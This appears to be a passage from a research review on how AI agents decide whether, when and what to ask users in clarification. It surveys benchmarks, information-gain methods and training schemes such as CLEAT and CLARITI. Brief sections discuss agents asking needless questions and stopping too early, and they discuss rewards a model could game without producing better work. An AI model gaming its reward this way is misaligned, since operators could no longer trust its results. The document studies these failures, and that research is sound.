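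| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | No questions | Not stated |

Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but it asked in about half the sessions and every task had something missing, so it may still be asking too little. They also describe its questions about goals as late, but they are comparing them with the early window, which comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. These sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point. The most striking result is that Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing, even though the prompt nearly instructed it to ask.

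### Asking first or proceeding on a stated assumption

Some agents are designed to ask all their questions at the start. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark for building software from incomplete requirements, the agent questions a simulated client before it writes any code and then works without further guidance. This approach suits questions about goals, which matter from the first action, and it lets the operator answer everything in one sitting. REVOIR also asked all its questions first in a test on simulated household tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an agent that always asked, and it asked far fewer questions.

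The argument for proceeding without asking is that questions are often premature. The agent may be about to open the file that contains the answer, and the operator may not know what they want until they see a draft. Correcting a draft can also be easier than answering questions in advance. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct REVOIR's answers to trivia questions, REVOIR needed 2 to 4 clarifying questions and corrections in total, and its answers were slightly better than before. The other methods didn't take advantage of the chance to be corrected, and their totals went up.

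A wrong trivia answer is easy to spot and replace, but a 20-page report on the wrong kind of bleeding is not. This result therefore supports proceeding only where the operator will look at the work soon and can tell if it's wrong. For actions that can't be undone, stating an assumption helps only if the operator reads it before the agent acts, which amounts to asking a question.

In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate. It gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". This is sound advice, but it relies on the model's judgement, and *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which let a coding model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

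An agent could also list its assumptions and use the list to decide what to ask. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tests this on agents that turn an engineer's brief into a specification for software that designs the shape of a part. In one set-up, the agent's notes included an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of the 41 right ones. An engineer who checked every specification with a noted assumption would check 24 to find five wrong ones.

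When the agent could ask freely, it asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting it to items it had marked as assumed removed those questions but also lost three correct outcomes, because the agent didn't ask about some of the items it had marked. A stricter rule would make the agent settle every assumption that could change the design before it releases the specification. Nobody has tested that rule on this task, and it could bring back the unnecessary questions.

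## Choosing which question to ask

An agent that has decided to ask the operator a question usually has several to choose from. For example, a request for a report on a shop's best-selling products might leave three points open: whether to rank by revenue or by units sold, whether to subtract returned goods, and whether to cover the last month or the last year. With two readings of each point, the request has 2³ = 8 interpretations, assumed here to be equally likely.

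### Expected information gain

Entropy, the measure of disagreement among sampled programs, can also measure how unsure the agent is about the interpretation. Eight equally likely interpretations have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question q is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(q) = H(T) − Σ_y P(y | q) · H(T | y)

Here T is the interpretation the operator intends and y is a possible answer.

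If a request has eight equally likely interpretations, the agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. "Should I rank by revenue?" leaves four interpretations, or 2 bits, whatever the operator replies, so the question gains 1 bit. "Do you want last month's products, ranked by revenue, with returns subtracted?" tests a single interpretation. A "yes" has a probability of 1/8 and leaves no uncertainty, while a "no" has a probability of 7/8 and leaves seven interpretations, or 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so this question gains only 0.54 bits. An agent whose questions halve the list of interpretations always finds the right one in three questions. If it tests one interpretation at a time, it needs 4.4 questions on average and sometimes seven.

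A good yes-or-no question splits the probability evenly, which may not split the list of interpretations evenly. If one interpretation had a probability of one half, a question about it alone would gain a full bit of information. Unreliable replies reduce the gain. If the operator misreads the revenue question one time in ten and so answers it wrongly, its gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

Information gain predicts how efficient questions are when the only aim is to identify something. In *GuessingGame* (2025), where language models ask questions to work out a hidden answer, an increase of one standard deviation in information gain was associated with 43 per cent shorter games.

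An operator, however, wants a good report, and the most informative question can make almost no difference to the result, like the one about chart colours. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that the value of the most informative choice can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one.

*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out, however, that the value of information doesn't directly apply to interviews that aren't meant to inform a particular decision, even though information may still be worth pursuing in them.

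A fact can change the result without changing what the agent should do. In one task in *From Questions to Decisions*, the benchmark for planning agents, the agent plans a blend of sweets using outdated price records. The best possible profit is $2,800, but it would be $3,250 with the old glucose syrup price or $5,110 with the old maltose price. Only the maltose price change affects which blend is best, so the agent gains nothing by asking about the syrup.

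The value of a question also depends on what the agent has already learned. In a task about shared rides, an agent that knows only the records and doesn't learn that one vehicle must return early could produce a plan 35 per cent worse than the best one. If it already knows the other hidden facts, missing this one could make the plan less than 1 per cent worse. Learning that each ride has a 25-minute limit makes no difference by itself, but it does once the agent knows the other facts. An agent therefore can't rank its questions once and ask them in that order.

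### Questions written by language models

These calculations need a list of candidate questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the questions itself, an approach they called *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, in one of three forms: an invented example for the person to label, a yes-or-no question, or an open question.

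In the experiment, 388 people each spent up to five minutes explaining which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a prompt or labelled existing articles. The participants and GPT-4 then judged new cases separately, and the researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's answer.

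GATE did better than written prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts in all three domains, though the difference was not statistically significant for the moral questions. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. People can also misstate what they want in a written prompt. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

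GATE had GPT-4 judge how informative a question would be, while later systems calculate this. *CLAIM* (2026) writes several candidate questions and simulates an answer to each. It samples responses to the original request with and without that answer, groups them by meaning, and asks the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. *BED-LLM* (2025) also uses Bayesian experimental design, the theory of picking the most informative experiment, to choose questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to imitate a program that does this calculation, but the skill did not transfer to tasks left out of training.

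Other systems test whether the answer would change the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sample several questions from a language model and keep the one with the highest estimated value. *CONTRA*, a method for coding agents, writes two plausible answers to each candidate question and three programs for each answer. It runs all six programs on the same set of at least seven inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer agree on an output and most of the programs for the other agree on a different output.

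The test used 499 programming tasks, each with a list of the questions worth asking. Averaged over four models, 45 per cent of CONTRA's questions were on the list, compared with 17 per cent for ClarifyGPT, which asks when sampled programs disagree. CONTRA also found more of the listed questions, 38 per cent against 28 per cent. But the finished programs improved much less. For example, 64.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's programs were correct with CONTRA and 64.0 per cent with ClarifyGPT.

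### What matters, and what the operator can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing information does the most harm in software work. They started with 112 badly underspecified issues (problem reports) from real software projects and sorted the missing information into six kinds. They then had GPT-5 rewrite 500 issues to remove some of these kinds of information. On a sample of 700 rewrites, a coding agent's success rate was 23.7 per cent, down from 43.8 per cent with the full text.

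The researchers used *Shapley values* to divide the loss among the six kinds. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding one piece of information, taken over every order in which the pieces could arrive. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20 per cent of tasks with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 34 per cent with only the message, 24 per cent with only the behaviour and 42 per cent with both. The message adds 14 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 16. The behaviour adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 6. The two values add up to 22 points, the total gain from having both pieces.

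The researchers applied this calculation to a model that predicted success from the kinds of information present. They then used the results to train CLARITI, an eight-billion-parameter model that writes questions.

| Kind of information | Share of total importance | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
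| Version and environment | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

An error message probably helps so much because it often names the file where the program failed. The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that people often omit information that matters less, but their table and text conflict. The table shows error information missing from 65 per cent of the 112 issues and expected behaviour missing from 33 per cent, while the text reverses the two figures. If the table is right, people most often omit the most useful kind of information.

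An important question is useless if the operator can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened version did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as an error trace or a Python version, while unanswerable ones were about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run.

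As models asked more questions, a smaller share of them were answerable and the agent's success levelled off. Part of the reason must be that each issue has a limited number of gaps. If an issue lacks two facts and the model asks about those first, asking three more questions lowers the answerable share from two out of two to two out of five. The measure is also strict, because a real user may know things they never wrote down.

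CLARITI's training rewarded four properties of its questions equally: asking for information missing from the issue, being specific to the issue, being answerable, and concerning an important kind of information. A set of questions that failed an early check received no reward for the later ones. The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened issues, with a simulated user that answered from the full versions.

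| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | None |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the importance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| CLARITI before reward training | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
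| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | None |

CLARITI closed three quarters of the performance gap between the shortened and the full issues. Its lead over GPT-5 was only three issues out of 250, so its main advantage was asking 41 per cent fewer questions. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and version numbers. GPT-5 asked for a small project with its generated typesetting code, and also asked whether that code contained explicit spaces, a question few users could answer.

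Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm, because success fell to 24.4 per cent without the answerability reward. The table supports this only weakly, since the share of answerable questions barely changed and GPT-5 nano solved more tasks with the same share. Before reward training, CLARITI had a slightly higher share than the final version but solved far fewer tasks. Even the final version got answers to only about one question in three, which a human operator would tolerate less than a simulated one.

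### Strange cases and trivial ones

The "weird" questions that jessicat warns about may concern cases that nobody can judge. If a tank classifier searches for the picture whose label is least certain, it may produce a blend of a tank and a tree. The classifier gives each label a probability of one half, so it calculates that the operator's answer will provide one bit of information. But an operator who can't tell what the picture shows will answer at random whichever interpretation is correct, so the answer provides no information. To avoid such questions, the classifier has to predict when the operator won't know.

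The other remedy, drawing questions only from realistic cases, may exclude the case that matters. A realistic model of street scenes would contain no smiling mechanical dolls, so a system that used it would never ask whether dolls count as happy people.

Soares describes the opposite failure, in which the operator can answer every question but hardly any of them matter. In his example, a system that has learned from examples of happy and suffering people spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation. It doesn't ask whether the people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. To a system that knows nothing about people, each of these three features might or might not matter, and each answer provides one bit of information.

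To rank possible questions, the system needs to estimate how likely the operator is to care about each feature and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose it estimates a 1 per cent chance that wind matters and a 90 per cent chance that brains do. Wrongly ignoring a feature means a loss of 10 for wind and 1,000 for brains, and needlessly insisting on either means a loss of 50. Without asking, the system should ignore wind, at an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and insist on brains, at an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. Asking about brains would therefore avoid 50 times as much expected loss as asking about wind. But all these numbers come from a model of what people care about, so the system must already know a good deal about human values to ask sensibly about the rest.

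Soares suggests that a system with a refined enough model of its operators may already contain information about which ambiguities are important, though its designers must still make the system use that information. He also mentions studying how people learn concepts from few examples, or finding a compact criterion for identifying important ambiguities.

Language models have since supplied much of the general knowledge needed to choose a question, but they are worse at working out which facts matter for a particular plan. *From Questions to Decisions* pairs facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that didn't before submitting a plan. On the 17 larger tasks whose best plans the researchers could compute exactly, the models no longer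 favoured the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and learned only 37 per cent of those facts. The operator had stated the goal, so these models mainly failed to work out how each fact would affect it.

### Open questions, batches and defaults

The form of a question affects how hard it is to answer and how good the answer is. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), people questioned by a conversational AI gave clearer answers when they could choose from options than when they wrote freely. However, according to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), survey researchers have found that the choice and order of options can steer people away from the correct answer, although open questions may take more effort.

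*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant, Aporia, that at first had users write out every answer to its questions. This overloaded early testers, so the researchers changed to yes-or-no questions with an optional comment. In the main study, 14 programmers each did one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, which mostly presents a written plan. The programmers made three times as many design decisions with Aporia. When they later described how their program behaved, 4.7 per cent of the rules they stated were wrong, compared with 12.1 per cent with Claude Code. Aporia also kept an editable list of decisions and wrote tests for them, so the questions may not account for all of these differences. Some participants found some of the questions irrelevant, and one called them "too detailed" at some moments and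 "too obvious" at others.

Offering options works only if the right one is among them. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* warns that real engineers may be unable to match a requirement to any of the proposed choices, so a comment box or a "none of these" option seems essential. Specific options don't guarantee success either. Gulati and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more tasks than GPT-5.2, even though Claude asked broader questions about format while GPT-5.2 asked pointed ones, such as whether to use the first quarter of the financial or the calendar year.

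Batching questions interrupts the operator less often but gives them more to read each time. In *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-5-Coder tended to combine its questions and needed 1.5 turns on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder spread them over 2.4. Asking one at a time lets the agent drop questions that earlier answers have settled. When CONTRA, running on GPT-5-mini, reconsidered its list after each reply, 36 per cent of its questions were useful, compared with 21 per cent when it did not. Reconsidering the list made it miss only slightly more of the questions worth asking. A sensible compromise is to batch questions that don't depend on one another and leave the rest for later. Aporia shows five questions at a time because its early testers were overwhelmed when it showed more and idle when it showed fewer.

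A proposed default saves effort, but accepting it is weak evidence of what the operator wants. If half of operators want revenue and half want units, the agent proposes revenue, and half of those who want units accept without thinking, then 75 of every 100 operators accept but only 50 want revenue. The agent can therefore be only 67 per cent sure that an operator who accepts wants revenue. A participant who used Claude Code in the Aporia study said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

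Showing an alternative beside the default should make careless acceptance less likely. A version of CONTRA built into Claude Code reports what the request left open, what the agent chose and what else it could have chosen. On 40 tasks, it raised the share of reported decisions that included all three from 2.9 to 46.3 per cent. The test didn't measure whether developers caught more mistakes. People may also check a response less carefully once an assistant has consulted them. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered two-option questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check the response, although they did not rate it as significantly more useful.

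## Training language models to ask

Su and Cardie found that language models often detect that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway, which they attributed to training that rewards direct answers. Two kinds of training reward direct answers. In one, people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. In the other, an automatic grader checks each reply against a known answer.

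### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Raters usually judge a single reply without seeing what would have happened next. Suppose an operator asks for a report on a shop's best-selling products, and raters compare a finished report ranked by revenue with a reply that asks whether to rank by revenue or by units sold. If 80 of 100 raters take "best-selling" to mean revenue, most of those 80 will prefer the finished report, and only the other 20 have a reason to prefer the question. The model therefore learns to write the revenue report, although asking would have led to the right report for all 100.

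Automatic graders create a similar incentive. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that graders reward guessing because they give no credit for abstaining. If a grader counts a question as abstaining, a model that is 20 per cent sure of its best guess will score higher on average by guessing than by asking, even if hearing the answer would let it be right 90 per cent of the time.

| Grading rule | Expected score for guessing | Expected score for asking |
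|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 for anything else | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for a question | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong, with an answer to any question before grading | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Under the first rule, the model should guess however unsure it is. Under the second, it should not guess when it is less than 50 per cent sure, but a good question scores zero, the same as a pointless one or "I don't know". The third rule rewards a question for what the answer lets the model do. It also requires someone to answer thousands of questions during training, so researchers use a *simulated user*, usually another language model.

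### Judging a question by the turns that follow

Zhang, Knox and Choi applied this idea to preference training in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024). They simulate several users who each mean something different by the same ambiguous question. Each user answers the model's clarifying question, and the model then answers the original question. Training favours the clarifying question that best helps the model recover what each user meant.

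For example, three simulated users might ask when the first Harry Potter film came out, one meaning Britain, one Japan and one Brazil. If the model asks which country they mean, it can give each user the right date. If it asks whether they mean the film or the book, all three say the film, and the model still has to guess the country.

CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates longer stretches of conversation. Its reward combines task performance, efficiency and engagement, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026). CollabLLM's developers also tested it with real people on open-ended writing tasks.

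An agent that asks a question and gets a good result might have done just as well without asking. To give the question the right amount of credit, training has to compare the conversation with one in which the agent didn't ask.

### CLEAT compares asking with carrying on

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent together with a small network, the *controller*, which predicts how much each possible question would help. In one of their examples, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers wouldn't help, but asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice.

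Training repeats these steps:

1. At some point in a conversation, a fixed program lists up to six pieces of missing information that the agent could ask for.
2. The system picks two of them. It favours questions that the controller rates highly for the first, but ignores those ratings for the second, so questions that the controller undervalues still get tried.
3. It runs the rest of the conversation five times with the same simulated user and the same hidden goal. The agent carries on as it normally would in two runs, first asks for the first piece of information in two, and first asks for the second piece in one.
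4. The controller learns to predict the differences between the results. The agent learns from the result of each run, measured against the runs in which it carried on.

The value of asking for a piece of information z, given the conversation so far h, is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Q is the expected result if the agent first asks for z, and V is the expected result if it carries on. The agent may still choose to ask questions as it carries on, so g measures only what the extra question adds.

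Suppose the two runs without the extra question score 0.4 and 0.6, the two that ask about the deadline score 0.9 and 1.0, and the one that asks about the airline scores 0.5. The estimated value is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 for the deadline question and zero for the airline question. One such estimate is very noisy, but the full schedule allows up to 10,000 runs. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

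The value of a question depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent gains nothing by asking if it ignores the answer, and gains little if it can handle the missing information well by itself. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the task was to write a script that calculates an average from a data file. Before training, the agent's script always used the first column. After training, its script let the user choose a column by name, so asking about the column became less useful. The controller therefore has to keep learning as the agent changes. When the researchers froze the controller at the start of training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests.

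With Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, though some of its leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. On IN3, a test made up of instructions labelled as vague or complete, CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague ones. It correctly chose whether to ask or proceed on 83.95 per cent of all the instructions, compared with 65.7 per cent for the untrained model and 77.5 per cent for a model trained to imitate good conversations. Because CLEAT's overall score was lower than its score on the vague instructions, it must have asked unnecessarily about more than 16 per cent of the complete ones.

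GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares the results of several attempts at the same task, reached 66.1 per cent on this measure. A version of CollabLLM that Huang and colleagues adapted to the same model reached 67.9 per cent. Part of CLEAT's advantage comes from its list of possible questions, since GRPO reached 70.0 per cent when given the same list.

The researchers also compared three model sizes on problems with missing information and problems with a false premise. "Fully clarified" means that the conversation settled every missing or false point before the final answer.

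| Type of problem | Measure | Parameters | Untrained | GRPO | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Correct answer | 1.7 billion | 31.9% | 27.7% | 36.9% |
| Missing information | Correct answer | 4 billion | 38.7% | 39.7% | 48.4% |
| Missing information | Correct answer | 8 billion | 45.2% | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| Missing information | Fully clarified | 1.7 billion | 24.5% | 23.0% | 27.6% |
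| Missing information | Fully clarified | 4 billion | 24.2% | 24.0% | 34.9% |
| Missing information | Fully clarified | 8 billion | 26.4% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| False premise | Correct answer | 1.7 billion | 47.8% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| False premise | Correct answer | 4 billion | 57.2% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| False premise | Correct answer | 8 billion | 61.1% | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| False premise | Fully clarified | 1.7 billion | 27.0% | 28.9% | 36.2% |
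| False premise | Fully clarified | 4 billion | 41.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| False premise | Fully clarified | 8 billion | 51.5% | 54.2% | 59.8% |

CLEAT did best at every model size, but its lead over GRPO in correct answers to problems with missing information shrank from about 9 points in the two smaller models to 2 points in the largest. The largest model also fully clarified fewer of these problems than the middle one, which shows that a model can get better at answering without getting better at clarifying. All three models were small, so it is unclear what would happen with much larger ones.

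In one problem, the agent had to find an odd number t below 23 such that t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a certain number, called the modulus. The researchers had removed the modulus from the question. CLEAT asked for it, learned that it was 23, and correctly answered 17. The agents trained with GRPO and with another method, ACT, each assumed a modulus and got the problem wrong.

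CLEAT's training requires repeating the same conversation five times, so it can't be done with real people, who would remember the earlier conversations. Huang and colleagues also tested it only with simulated users.

### Learning under a limit on questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask people about the picture they want from an image generator. They started with 479 very detailed descriptions of photographs and split each into at least 20 details. For each description, they hid between 1 and 15 details and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. They gave a simulated user the full description and instructed it to reveal only what the assistant asked about.

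After asking its questions, the assistant writes a final description of the picture. Its reward is

reward = hidden details in the final description / k

where k is the number of hidden details. In one case, the request described a yellow caution sign on a pole but left out eight details, including the horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it. An assistant that recovered six of the eight would earn 0.75.

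During training, the assistant has 32 conversations about each request. Each conversation's credit is its reward minus the group's average, so a reward of 0.75 in a group averaging 0.5 gives a credit of 0.25. A detail that the assistant can guess without asking tends to appear in all 32 descriptions, so it adds little to any conversation's credit.

During training, the assistant always asked k questions, without knowing k, unless the user stopped it. One version trained with a *patient* user who answered everything. Another trained with an *impatient* user, whose chance of giving up after at most b of B questions was

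P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

Here p is the number of questions the user answers. With a limit of ten questions, the impatient user has a 35 per cent chance of giving up by the fifth.

The researchers tested the assistants on 78 new pictures. With a patient user and one question per hidden detail, the untrained Qwen3-8B model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details. The assistant trained with the patient user recovered 78.2 per cent, and the one trained with the impatient user 76.4 per cent. Without questions, the three recovered 14.8, 13.6 and 18.2 per cent respectively, so nearly all the improvement came from asking. Training with an impatient user gave no clear advantage even when the test user was impatient.

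When the trained assistants could decide when to stop asking questions, they stopped too early. With patient users, the two versions asked 1.9 and 4.8 fewer questions than there were hidden details. Across all the tests where they chose when to stop, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number of questions. This is probably because training taught them what to ask but never included the decision to stop.

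The researchers then tested the patient-trained assistant with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph and wrote a request for a picture like it, then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained model.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
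| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Increase in similarity between the generated image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant's questions improved the image about twice as much, although both gains were small on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. People answered fewer questions, but the questions and answers were longer. The assistant kept asking until the person stopped it, so the lower number means that people stopped sooner. They may have felt they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, or tired of the long questions. The study did not measure how tiring the questions were.

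### How a reward can go wrong

The simplest way to encourage questions is to reward the model for each one. If a completed task earns 1 point and a question earns 0.1, ten pointless questions earn as much as finishing the task. Rewarding information instead of questions rules out some pointless questions, but not those whose answers make no difference to the work. When Huang and colleagues used expected information, instead of expected benefit, to choose which questions CLEAT practised, success on airline tasks fell to 23.3 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent for the normal version and 26.7 per cent with no guidance. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. Rewarding the qualities of a question, as CLARITI does, carries a similar risk, because the model can earn the reward without producing better work.

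An assistant with a limit on the number of questions can still ask longer ones. In the picture experiments with simulated users, training made each question 22 to 37 words longer on average. Pranav M R and colleagues also checked whether the assistant was exploiting the simulated user, which was supposed to give one detail at a time. When the simulated user answered the patient-trained assistant, 31 per cent of its answers gave two or more hidden details. Only 1 per cent of the details it revealed were ones the assistant hadn't asked about, so the assistant mostly earned its reward by asking. But 81 per cent of the details came from questions that named only a topic, such as the background, rather than a particular property. Asking broad questions works well with a user who answers them fully and accurately, but real operators may not.

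Huang and colleagues used one language model both to play the user and to judge the results, in training and in testing, so the test scores would rise even if their agent learned habits that suit only that model. The picture study gives better evidence that training with a simulated user carries over to people, but its participants could see the photograph throughout. An operator who is still deciding what they want may be much harder to question.

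Penalizing each question accounts for the operator's time, but it can teach an agent to stop asking too soon. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each task it completes and loses 0.15 points for each question. If it succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks without a question and 70 per cent with one, asking lowers its average score by 0.05 points, so it learns not to ask. With practice, it might have learned to use the answers well enough to succeed 90 per cent of the time, which would have outweighed the penalty. An agent that no longer asks gets no such practice, which is a good reason for CLEAT to keep trying questions that its controller rates poorly.

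The reward also has to reflect how much harm a failure would do. If training deducts 1 point for every failure and 0.05 for every question, it discourages a question that would remove a 2 per cent chance of failure, whether the failure would be a badly formatted chart or the loss of the only copy of a file.

Removing the penalty for asking does not guarantee the right number of questions either. The picture assistants stopped asking too early, although they faced no penalty for questions. CLEAT, whose reward on IN3 appears to include no such penalty, asked questions about too many instructions that were already complete.

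### What developers say they want

Anthropic says it trains its model, Claude, to ask when a task is ambiguous. But it also trains Claude to proceed when instructions are vague, according to Cat Wu, who works on the company's coding agent. In an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, she advised people to be specific, but said that when they aren't, "we teach Claude to make good assumptions". She also said that users dislike it when the agent finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue.

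These aims are compatible because asking for permission to continue is different from asking what the operator meant. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, generally relies on good judgement more than strict rules. This leaves Claude to decide which gaps in its instructions are worth asking about.

OpenAI takes a similar position. Its 2025 Model Spec tells models to ask where appropriate, and the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models acting on a person's behalf should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

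OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec at least twice. Its *Model Release Notes* report that an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of product announcements, lists another update on 29 October that gave clearer guidance on human intent, oversight and side effects.

How often a model asks depends heavily on the tests developers use, because broad principles like these don't determine it. Wu told Willison that when her team changes the agent's standing instructions, it first tests whether the agent can do a task given a complete definition and all the code. A clarifying question can't improve the result, because nothing is missing. The team also tests for behaviour that users have complained about, including needless check-ins. The complaints probably overrepresent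 needless questions, since users notice those at once but may not discover a wrong assumption for weeks, if at all.

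## Testing whether a system asks when it should

Tests with complete instructions can't show whether an agent asks when it should, so researchers have built tests whose instructions have known gaps. These tests have to count both asking too little and asking too much, and the most obvious scores can miss either problem.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 40 ambiguous and 60 clear. *Recall* is the share of the ambiguous tasks on which the agent asks. *Precision* is the share of its questions that fall on ambiguous tasks. The *F1 score* is high only when both are high:

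F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares four made-up agents. Each asks at most one question per task, and completes every clear task and every ambiguous task it asks about. When an agent doesn't ask about an ambiguous task, it guesses right half the time.

| Agent | Asks on ambiguous tasks | Asks on clear tasks | Ask rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
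| Asks selectively | 32 of 40 | 8 of 60 | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 96 |
| Asks at random | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 88 |
| Always asks | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 57% | 100 |
| Never asks | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0% | Undefined | 0% | 0% | 80 |

The first two agents have the same ask rate, although the second ignores the task. The agent that always asks ranks first on task success. The agent that never asks still scores a respectable 80, despite being wrong on 20 of its 40 guesses.

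F1 weighs both kinds of error equally, even when one would do more harm. It also depends on precision, which varies with the share of tasks that are ambiguous. If only 5 of the 100 tasks were ambiguous, the selective agent would ask about 4 of those and about 13 of the 95 clear ones, and its precision would fall from 80 to 24 per cent. A test made up mostly of ambiguous tasks therefore overstates how precise an agent will be when most of its instructions are clear.

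### Tests of the newest models

*AM-Bench* tested five models on 48 tasks in each of four *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. Each combination of model, harness and task had three runs with complete instructions and three with each of the six kinds of gap, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the task and obeys the constraints in the complete instructions.

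Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have performed with answers, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and program on the complete version.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | Not applicable |
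| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, because agents asked more often in those runs. An answer can only help if the agent asks, so the estimated gain of 24 percentage points means that agents asked in at least 24 per cent of them. When a constraint was missing, the estimates imply that agents asked in at most 11 per cent of runs. An agent can't proceed without a goal, but it can finish a task without learning that part of it is forbidden.

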